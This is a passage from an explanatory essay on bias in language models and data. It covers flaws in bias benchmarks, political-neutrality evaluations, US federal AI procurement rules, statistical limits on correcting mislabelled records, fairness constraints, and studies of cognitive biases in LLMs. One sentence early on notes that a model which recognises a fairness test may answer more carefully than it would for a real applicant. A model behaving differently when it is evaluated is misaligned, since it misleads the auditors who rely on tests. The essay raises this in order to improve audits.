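where $p$ is how often the model picks that option. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that position makes no difference. But some questions have more than two options, and a model that chose at random would pick the first only 36.8% of the time, for a score of 0.74. A model that favours the first option just enough to pick it half the time would get a perfect 1.

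Refusals can also make a model look unbiased. In one part of *CogBias*, the questions describe people of different backgrounds but don't give enough information to answer, so the correct response is "Cannot be determined". A model that always gave this response would get all of these questions right, whatever stereotypes it had learned. The test therefore also needs questions that do give enough information, which the same model would get wrong.

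A model can also do well on a familiar test because it learned the answers from its training text. Zhou and colleagues use the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. So many web pages explain this that a language model can answer correctly without being any better at resisting tempting answers. New questions with the same structure would help show whether it has learned to resist them or only memorised the answer. A model that recognises a fairness test might also respond more carefully than it would to a real applicant, so an audit should look as much like normal use as possible.

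### Political neutrality

Political questions are harder to test because people disagree about the answers. Developers usually test for equal treatment of opposing views instead.

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. A language model grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully than the others, and refusing to answer without good reason. A month later Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which describes a test using 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing political positions. A language model compares the answers to each pair and grades whether the chatbot helped both sides equally well, whether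 it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

The two methods could disagree about the same chatbot. If it wrote an equally angry essay for whichever side asked, it could do well on Anthropic's measure of equal help, but OpenAI's grader should mark it down for inflaming the user. If it always argued slightly better for one party, each answer might look acceptable alone, but the difference would be easier to see if a grader compared the answers in pairs.

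Both methods depend on a choice of topics and a judgement about which positions are opposites. Both also use a language model as the grader, which may share the slant of the chatbot it is grading. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. For example, if crime fell last year, a chatbot that writes equally confident reports saying that it fell and that it rose has treated the two claims equally, but one of its reports is false.

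### US federal purchasing rules

US federal rules for buying language models require both accuracy and neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how federal agencies are to carry out President Trump's July 2025 executive order. Its first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

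Because this last rule includes the word "intentionally", a developer would not break it if a model picked up an unintended political slant from its training text, though the model might still fall short of the general requirement to be neutral. People also disagree about what counts as a dogma. The executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), while the memo's version of the principle gives none.

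The memo mainly requires agencies to collect documents. It does not prescribe a test or set a passing score. Every vendor has to supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask about the developers' standing instructions to the model, the model's content filters, and the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

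The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since moved away from this language in a new contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the clause, along with the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must report any change that materially increases bias in a model's output within seven days. The government may run its own tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that a formal rulemaking process will follow, so the clause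 could still change.

The Pentagon has kept the original principles. The memo from the Office of Management and Budget exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for putting the principles into contracts. Harper reports that compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. A company could therefore sell the same model to the Pentagon with a promise of ideological neutrality and to another agency with a promise of reasonable efforts to be objective.

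## Whether bias can be found and corrected from the data alone

An auditor with the payment slips can see that the bank's prediction for group B is too low, but the bank has only its records. People who think bias can be repaired and people who think a model must inherit it disagree partly about whether the records could be enough to correct the prediction. Statisticians have worked out fairly precisely when such records are enough. In nearly every case, the correction depends on some fact about how the errors arose that is not in the data.

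### A formula for wrongly recorded outcomes

Clerks can make two kinds of mistake. Here the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of repayments that they record as defaults, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of defaults that they record as repayments. The recorded rate is therefore

$$\text{recorded} = \text{true} \times (1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - \text{true}) \times \text{FPR}$$

and solving for the true rate gives

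$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{recorded} - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

In group B, the clerks recorded 200 of 800 repayments as defaults and recorded all the real defaults correctly. The false-negative rate is 0.25 and the false-positive rate is 0, so the formula gives a repayment rate of 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8, which is correct.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects the marks that one language model gives another with the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Suppose the judging model passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If a chatbot is right half the time, the judge will pass 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of its answers. The formula converts that 60% back to the chatbot's true accuracy, (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%.

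*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is fragile when the recorder does little better than chance. If clerks marked 50% of repayments and 45% of defaults as repaid, the correction would divide by the difference, 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the recorded rate would move the estimate by 20 points.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to supply the error rates. The bank's records for B are equally compatible with all of these histories:

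| Borrowers who repaid | Repayments recorded as defaults | Defaults recorded as repayments | Repayments in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | none | 60% |
| 75% | a fifth | none | 60% |
| 80% | a quarter | none | 60% |
| 50% | none | a fifth | 60% |

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if only one value of it could have produced the available data. B's repayment rate is not identifiable from the records. More records from the same clerks would not rule out any of the four rows, which is why the agent that doubted its records learned nothing about the clerks by reading them.

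### More information about each borrower

Real records contain more than a group letter, but Bakshi and Maity (2023) proved in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* that patterns in details such as income or savings usually don't reveal the errors. This is true even when the clerks do better than chance and make mistakes at the same rate whatever the borrower's other characteristics, and when the learner has unlimited data and knows what share of people really repaid. The learner only has to work out whether each kind of borrower is more likely than not to repay.

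Suppose the bank somehow knows that 80% of B repaid, while its records show 60%. The clerks may have lost a quarter of the repayments. Or they may have lost 30% of the repayments and recorded 20% of the defaults as repayments, which also gives 60%. Now take borrowers with few savings, 40% of whom are recorded as having repaid. Under the first explanation, their true rate is 0.4 / 0.75, or 53%. Under the second, it is (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.5, or 40%. The best classification of these borrowers depends on which explanation is right, and the bank can't tell from its records because they fit both.

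The theorem's one exception is a yes-or-no outcome where the two answers are equally common. If half of all borrowers repay, a kind of borrower with a 50% chance of repaying will have the same recorded repayment rate as the whole population, because both contain the same mix and the clerks make the same mistakes on both. Any kind of borrower with a higher recorded rate is therefore more likely than not to repay, whatever the error rates are. But Bakshi and Maity point out that nobody can verify the even split without outside information. The exception also gives only a cut-off at 50%, and the bank needs one at 70%.

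With a stronger assumption about the shape of the data, a lender can work out the error rates. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) notes that they are identifiable if the true outcomes follow a logistic model, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose recorded repayment rises with income but levels off at 75%. Because the curve should approach 100%, a lender that trusts the model will conclude that the clerks failed to record a quarter of the repayments. But if a quarter of even the richest borrowers really default, the method will correct for errors that the clerks didn't make.

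### When a fairness constraint recovers the best rule

Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved a more hopeful result in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They assume that the data about group A are correct but the data about group B are biased: some positive examples are missing, some are mislabelled as negative, or both. A learner that minimises its errors on such data may reject everyone in B. They asked whether a fairness constraint could prevent this and so make the learner more *accurate* about the real world.

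The *equal opportunity* constraint works best. Among people recorded as having repaid, the model must approve the same share in both groups.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 borrowers, 500 with strong files and 500 with weak ones. In both groups, 80% of those with strong files repay and 20% of those with weak files do. A lender that wants to make as few mistakes as possible should approve the strong files and refuse the weak ones. But clerks have recorded half of B's repayments as defaults, among strong and weak files alike, so the records show repayments for only 200 of B's strong files and 50 of its weak ones.

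| Rule | Apparent mistakes in A | Apparent mistakes in B | Total | Share of recorded repayers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong files in both groups | 200 | 350 | 550 | 80% in A, 80% in B |
| Approve strong files in A, nobody in B | 200 | 250 | 450 | 80% in A, 0% in B |
| Approve nobody | 500 | 250 | 750 | 0% in both |
| Approve everybody | 500 | 750 | 1,250 | 100% in both |

Without a constraint, the learner selects the rule that refuses everyone in B, because that rule appears to make the fewest mistakes. The equal opportunity constraint excludes it. The remaining rule that performs best on the biased records also performs best in reality.

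The proof first shows that the best rule satisfies the constraint. The clerks' mistakes fall on B's repayers at random, so the repayers still visible in the records are a fair sample of all of them, and the best rule approves 80% of that sample, as it does in A. The constraint also means that a learner can refuse everyone in B only if it refuses everyone in A too, which would add many errors on A's correct records. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, the learner recovers the best rule no matter how many of B's repayments the clerks misrecord, unless they misrecord all of them.

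Other constraints can exclude the best rule. Requiring equal error rates of both kinds excludes it here, because the best rule would approve 20% of recorded defaulters in A but 40% in B, where many people recorded as defaulters actually repaid. Statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates, excludes the best rule when repayers are missing from the data. If files predicted repayment perfectly and half of B's 500 repayers were missing from the records, the best rule would approve half of the people on file in A and a third of those in B.

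A lender could also give each of B's recorded repayments extra weight until the groups' rates match. In the example, each would count three times, and the learner would approve the strong files again. But two biases can offset each other, so that the rates already match. Suppose 200 of every 800 job applicants in each group are suitable. In B's data, 400 of the 600 unsuitable applicants are missing and half of the suitable ones are labeled unsuitable. Then 100 of the remaining 400 are labeled suitable, which is 25%, the same as in A, so reweighting would change nothing.

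### What the recovery result assumes

Blum and Stangl assume that the best rule approves the same share of both groups and is equally accurate in both, which implies that the two groups really repay equally often. They accept that this may not be realistic everywhere, but say it is realistic for some crimes, which different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

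The result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups repay equally often. Suppose the invented bank had records on 2,000 borrowers from A and 1,000 from B, and knew only their group letters. By its records, lending to everyone would earn €200,000 on A and lose €100,000 on B, so under equal opportunity it would lend to everyone. If the clerks misrecorded B's repayments, that is the best decision. If B's records are correct, the bank loses €100,000 on every 1,000 loans to B. The records and the constraint are the same in both cases, so whether the decision is right depends on whether the assumption is true.

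The errors also have to be spread evenly across B's repayers. If all 250 of B's lost repayments in the earlier example came from strong files, the best rule would approve only 60% of B's recorded repayers, and equal opportunity would exclude it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* extends the theorem to any distribution of data and any class of rules, but still requires the most accurate rule in the class to be fair.

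Wrong labels also do more damage when a model can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment with medical images in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, the same proportion as in the bank's records. They trained models on the original and altered labels and tested all of them on the original ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the group was hard to infer from the image, because the models could learn what disease looks like from the other group and apply it to everyone. Where the groups were easier to separate, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group. The bank's model is the worst case because it is given the group letter directly. In a similar comparison, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that wrong labels harmed fairness considerably more than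 having few examples of a group. In both studies, the researchers could measure the harm because they had introduced the errors themselves and kept the original labels.

### Unfairness that survives the adjustment

In Blum and Stangl's model, repayers are missing from the data at random. In practice, people are usually missing because an earlier decision-maker reviewed their files and rejected them. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, showed that enforcing equal opportunity can then leave a model unfair to the group that suffered the earlier prejudice.

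Suppose groups A and B each have 800 creditworthy applicants, spread evenly over four credit scores. An earlier lender gave loans to all of them in A, but in B only to those with the top two scores. Every recorded outcome is correct. A bank now wants to approve half of the creditworthy people in each group, and it uses the lender's records to set a minimum score for each. For A, it accepts the top two scores. For B, the records contain only 400 creditworthy people, all with the top two scores, so the bank accepts only the top score. These minimum scores satisfy equal opportunity on the records, but among all applicants, the bank approves 400 of the 800 creditworthy people in A and only 200 of the 800 in B.

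Kallus and Zhou say that the earlier lender gave group A more "benefit of the doubt". They prove that if past decisions favored one group in this way, a model adjusted for fairness on the resulting data will still disadvantage the other group.

They also tested the idea on New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that, among the people stopped, it wrongly targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that in the city's whole population it would still wrongly target 11% of innocent white people, but 14% of Black, 15% of Black Hispanic and 20% of white Hispanic people. For these estimates, they gave more weight to people from precincts and racial groups that the police had stopped less often. They assumed that, within a precinct and racial group, the people stopped resembled the other residents in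 every other recorded respect, including the officers' reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe, so the percentages are better evidence that the problem can occur than of its size.

This reweighting is valid only if selection depended solely on recorded facts. Bias reversal, in which prejudiced searches make a model more lenient, can occur only if officers also acted on things they didn't record. The stop records cannot show whether officers did so, because that depends on the missing information.

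Recent research on selective labels mostly aims to determine how much uncertainty remains given the data. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), if decision-makers used unrecorded information, the data may give only a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires assuming that they used only recorded information and that every kind of person had some chance of being selected.

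The range of default rates consistent with a lender's data can be very wide. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the online lender LendingClub, which issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and rejected 337,277 applications. The default rate among all applicants would have been 2.2% if everyone rejected would have repaid, and 88.6% if they would all have defaulted. Lenders try to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called *reject inference*. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examined a well-known example from a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and concluded that the data were not enough to determine what the method was supposed to correct.

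### Inferring what people want from what they do

Some systems learn what people want by watching what they choose. Because people make mistakes, these systems have to work out both people's aims and their errors from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

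They describe a person with a *reward function* $R$, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which covers everything that turns those values into behaviour, including biases. The person's behaviour, or policy, is $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects them. A loan officer who refuses everyone in B could fit any of these descriptions:

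| What the officer wants | How the officer chooses |
|---|---|
| To stop people in B from borrowing | Effectively |
| Profit for the bank | Sensibly, but with a false belief that they default |
| To help people in B borrow | By always doing the opposite of what would work |
| Nothing | By following a fixed habit |

The last two seem absurd, but the usual way to exclude absurd theories, preferring simple ones, doesn't exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the officer's behaviour has 1,000 lines. Any complete explanation must also reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. "The officer wants nothing and does this" and "the officer wants to do exactly this" each need only a few more lines, so they are among the simplest explanations available.

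Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also doesn't distinguish their aims from the opposite aims. If we negate the reward function in any sensible explanation and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues the worst outcome instead of the best, the two changes cancel. The new explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour and is barely longer, but an assistant that relied on it would work against everything the person wants.

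Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to specify which habits are errors and how large each error is. This is a conjecture, and it is less convincing than the argument from the two minus signs, which does not depend on it. A long explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to generate a very long list of observations.

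The inference needs an assumption about how people err, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. Even the modest assumption that people usually act in ways that promote their aims rules out the possibility that the officer always does the opposite. An experiment could then distinguish prejudice from a false belief. If the officer started lending after seeing B's payment slips, a false belief was probably the cause. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them, so the problem is easy to overlook.

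### Models trained on human ratings

Developers face the same problem when they train chatbots on human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. A common assumption is that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

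where $r$ is the answer's true value to the rater and $\beta$ is how reliably the rater chooses the better one. If the gap in value is 2 and $\beta$ is 1, the rater prefers $a$ 88% of the time. A gap of 1 and a $\beta$ of 2 give the same 88%, so the ratings do not show whether one answer is much better or the rater is just more careful.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the formula also treats mistakes as noise around a fixed preference. Noise averages out over enough ratings, but a shared bias doesn't. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two answers in 70% of pairs. Longer answers may really be better in 70% of pairs, or they may be better in only half, with raters always choosing the longer answer when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. The correction formula gives (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.5 for the second case, but using it requires already knowing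 the 40%. Real reward models do favour longer answers, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) leaves open whether raters value informative answers, which tend to be longer, or simply like length.

A developer could find out whether raters favor length itself by padding some answers with useless text and checking whether raters still prefer them. This paired test provides information that ordinary ratings lack. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead uses a language model to estimate how likely it is that a bias affected each rating, and varies $\beta$ accordingly. This improved the reward model even though the estimates were imperfect. The extra information here comes from the language model's estimates, so a bias that it shares with the raters could go uncorrected.

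### Information that breaks the tie

If outcomes are on file but may be wrong, the most direct remedy is to check some of them. The bank could trace 100 randomly chosen borrowers from B through the payment slips to estimate B's repayment rate, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Choosing all 100 from B's recorded defaulters would give a more precise estimate. If half of them had really repaid, the estimate would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, with a standard error of about 2 points. This works only if the bank knows that the recorded repayments are right.

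Lee and colleagues do much the same for language model judges, using a sample of answers that people have also marked. For the judge described above and a chatbot whose answers it passes 30% of the time, about 200 such answers narrow the uncertainty interval to less than 10 percentage points. The same sample can correct a very large set of results, as long as the judge has the same error rates in both. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets developers write down how they think a bias arose, for example that lenders mislabelled only one group, and then estimate its size from a few cases with both biased and unbiased labels.

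Missing outcomes can't be looked up in existing records. To observe them, someone has to make decisions that the old policy would not have made. A lender, for example, can approve some applicants at random. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting the cost by making such loans only occasionally and only to applicants above a minimum score. The lender then doesn't learn whether applicants below that minimum would repay.

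Researchers can estimate missing outcomes without an experiment by comparing decision-makers, as they did with New York's bail judges. Suppose a bank with correct records assigns applicants from B to its loan officers at random. Officers who lend to 80% of them see 88% of the loans repaid, and officers who lend to 90% see 84% repaid. If the trend continues, an officer who lent to everyone would see 80% repaid. Even without assuming that it continues, the more lenient officers' results put the rate between 75.6% and 85.6%, depending on how many of the remaining tenth of applicants would have repaid. *Leniency Designs* (2025) explains that, besides random assignment, the method requires the choice of officer to affect outcomes only through the lending decision. If strict officers also chased late payments harder, the comparison would be misleading.

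Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used differences in strictness among New York bail judges to build a model, rather than only audit one, in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. They estimated how each input differed between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and removed that difference before fitting the model. If Black defendants had half a conviction more, on average, than white defendants with the same potential, the method would subtract half a conviction from each Black defendant's record. A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential. The new model removed this gap and reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%, because it also corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. But it has to use race explicitly, which could expose a court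 to a claim of disparate treatment. A conventional model could also lead to a legal claim, for disparate impact.

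## Whether language models inherit human errors of judgement

Misleading records don't excuse a model for changing its answer when the evidence stays the same, though they may excuse a false belief. Suppose the bank shows a chatbot its file on an applicant from group B. If the chatbot puts the chance of repayment at 0.6 because the clerks recorded 60% repayment, the clerks may be to blame for any error in that estimate. But suppose the chatbot recommends the loan when the file reads "60% of similar borrowers repaid" and advises against it when the file reads "40% of similar borrowers defaulted". The two files contain the same information, so the clerks' mistakes can't explain why the advice changed.

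People make errors of judgement, and language models learn from what people write. A model's wrong answer is an inherited error only if the model errs in the same direction as people do, and does so because of human text rather than, say, the way it processes a list.

### How often models give the biased answer

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected about 2.8 million answers from 45 models. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases, filled in each one in 25 different ways, and worded every request at five levels of detail. Each scenario has an answer that a person with the bias would tend to choose. In one, a patient can pick a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate or one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon succeeds 89% of the time, so picking the second counts as framing bias.

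| Bias | Biased answers, all 45 models | o4-mini | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness (judging by resemblance to a type) | 53% | 28% | 57% |
| Framing (reacting to the wording) | 47% | 6% | 70% |
| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | 43% | 34% | 54% |
| Prospect theory (giving losses more weight than gains) | 40% | 19% | 59% |
| Interpretation (reading meaning into an ambiguous event) | 39% | 22% | 79% |
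| Anchoring | 37% | 28% | 44% |
| Availability (judging by examples that come to mind) | 17% | 2% | 36% |
| Confirmation (favouring what one already believes) | 12% | 3% | 60% |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest overall rate, 17.8%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model from Alibaba, had the highest, 57.3%.

The study counted biased answers without comparing them with answers to a neutral version of the question, so these figures are not rates of inherited error. In one example, people start laughing as you enter a room, and the possible answers are that this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that answered at random would score 67%. Random guessing could therefore account for much of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 79%.

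Some of the "biased" answers may even be correct. Another example describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in smart clothes, and asks which is the therapist. Choosing the smartly dressed person counts as representativeness bias. But if half of electricians and 5% of therapists would wear overalls, the smartly dressed person is 95% likely to be the therapist. People who judge by resemblance go wrong when they ignore how common each occupation is, and here there is one of each. If many of the scenarios are like this, the highest rate in the table partly measures good reasoning.

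The framing result is more convincing, because choosing the worse surgeon is a mistake by any standard. Larger models and models trained to reason before answering made fewer such mistakes. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave the biased answer to 18% of framing questions, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size. Knipper and colleagues saw no comparable improvement on the other biases. Adding detail to the request cut availability errors from 28% to 13% but raised overattribution from 33% to 48%.

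A low error rate can also reflect familiarity with a famous question. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva et al., 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, for the conjunction fallacy. Jev was asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It answered the well-known version correctly all 500 times and an edited version wrongly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95% in its wrong answers. In 30 further scenarios it was wrong 54% of the time, though it always got 11 of them right and nine of them wrong. A model that had learned the underlying rule, that two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone, would have applied it to both the famous and edited versions, but the results don't prove that Jev had memorised the famous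 one.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning

If models do pick up errors from human text, they could get them from the text used in pretraining or from the much smaller sets of instructions and answers that developers use afterwards, in *fine-tuning*. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two sources by fine-tuning two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the training examples, because chance alone can alter a model's behaviour. They then used paired tests to score each model on 32 biases.

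Models that shared instructions would have had similar scores if the instructions were the main source. Instead, models with the same pretraining were more alike. If the 32 scores are treated as coordinates, the average distance between two models was as follows:

| How the models are grouped | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| By pretraining | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| By instruction dataset | 1.24 | 1.28 |
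| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Pretraining mattered more than the choice of instructions, but models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues also found that biases varied with the random seed, somewhat more than factual knowledge did.

Fine-tuning also mattered. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both pretrained models scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After their developers' own fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Swapping the instructions mostly left the direction of each model's bias unchanged. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out.

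However, OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show that human writing caused their biases. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, whose architectures are much more alike, but these models also differ in more than their text. A cleaner test would pretrain the same architecture separately on different bodies of text, which Itzhak and colleagues thought too expensive. All four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and developers now do far more post-training, which may change more of what a model learned in pretraining.

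### Copying choices that reveal no preference

A model could acquire odd preferences even from sensible people if it copied what they did without working out why. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested for this in GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B, both from 2024. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that one Tenit was worth one Tana, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. The models then chose between a sure payment and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. In half of the runs, the currency names were swapped.

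The lottery always pays 10 units, so anyone who takes a sure 5 gives up half the money. In 17% of runs, the model took a sure 5 units when they were paid in the currency people favoured but not when they were paid in the other one. It did the same in 37.5% of runs when the sure payment was 10 units and sharing people's preference lost no money.

Favouring the currency that people prefer might be defensible, since it could be easier to spend. Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore reversed the amounts in their second study, so that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Someone with no preference between the currencies would make the same choices, because they would take the larger number. The first choice shows only that people value a Tana at no more than about 1.09 Tenits. But the models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every run that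 people preferred Tenits.

The wording of the prompt may have encouraged this inference. In both studies, the prompt said that people "tend to treat them differently" and then gave examples in which the same currency always won. A human reader might also conclude that people liked Tenits, but Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test people on the same text.

Their other two studies concerned *loss aversion*, which means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. The models could accept or reject coin tosses that paid $6 on one side and cost at least $2 on the other, with losses of up to $7 in one study and $10 in the other. If a model accepts the risk of losing $4 but not $5, it gives losses between 6/5 and 6/4 times the weight of gains, and Yechiam and Tarabeih take the midpoint, 1.35. A value of 1 means equal weight. Before choosing, the models read about either an invented experiment or real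 research:

| What the model read | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 people were loss averse | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 people were loss averse | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 people sought gains | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 people sought gains | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting strong loss aversion in people (1.96) | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting almost none (1.07) | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The size of the invented experiment made almost no difference, although it should have. If 60% of 43 people reject a bet, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the true share could easily be half. With 10,583 people, the standard error is about 0.5 points.

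GPT-4o weighted losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains when it had nothing to read. The figure was 1.79 after it read an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.52 after it read the whole paper, even though the paper describes loss aversion as disproportionate. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on human biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since models that read about an error start to make it.

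GPT-4o may instead have been answering as the people described in the prompt would, since the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, and that information was about how people choose. The invented experiments came without this instruction and still had an effect, so the instruction is probably not the whole explanation. In all four studies, though, the models read the text in the prompt, and a report may affect a model differently there than as one of billions of pages in its training data.

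The copying also depended on how the questions were asked. When GPT-4o judged all the coin tosses together, the behaviour it had read about affected its answers only for tosses where the possible gain equalled the possible loss, so copying people did not lower the expected payoff.

### Errors in the opposite direction

A model that had simply absorbed human errors would err in the same direction as people. In Kraishan's study of management decisions, the models clearly did so for only one of six biases. The study used five scenarios for each bias and 12,350 calls to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, most of them released in 2025. Each score in the table is the shift in the models' answers as a share of the answer scale, and a positive score means a shift in the human direction.

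| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | Models that shifted in the human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 7 of 7 |
| Availability | −0.04 | −0.07 to 0.01 | 1 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project) | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 | 0 of 7 |
| Confirmation | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 | 0 of 7 |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 | 0 of 7 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to 0.03 | 0 of 7 |

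A bias opposite to the human one is evidence that a model didn't simply copy human errors, but it doesn't make the model rational. A chatbot that is more likely to approve a loan after reading that 40% of borrowers defaulted than after reading that 60% repaid is as inconsistent as one with the usual human preference for the second wording, because the two wordings describe the same fact.

Kraishan suggests that post-training may have overcorrected the models' biases. The models may also have learned from the many books and articles that warn about these biases, and so avoid the expected mistake too strongly when they recognise the situation. They would then still have inherited something from people, but it would be their advice rather than their habits. Nobody has tested either explanation on these models. The loss aversion results may not show an error at all, because Kraishan notes that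 someone who simply maximised expected value would give much the same answers.

Five scenarios per bias are too few to establish most of the six biases. If a bias had no real direction, all five scenarios would still point the same way one time in 16, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Kraishan used a more sensitive test, but only anchoring and framing passed it after correction for testing six biases. Loss aversion had the largest average effect, but its results varied so much between scenarios that the interval includes zero. Calling the models thousands of times doesn't help, because collecting more answers to the same five scenarios doesn't show how the models would respond to a new one.

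The direction of a bias can also change with the task. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested models on finding security flaws in computer code. Anchors moved six models in the expected direction and GPT in the opposite direction. Mistral's direction depended on how strongly the anchor was worded. Jev's bias reversed between two versions of one framing problem. In the classic version, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave to the risky option by an average of 34 percentage points, as one would expect of people, but in the edited version it lowered that probability by 11 points. Jev's actual choices hardly changed, but shifts of that size would matter to a bank that lends whenever a probability passes 0.7.

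### Longer reasoning

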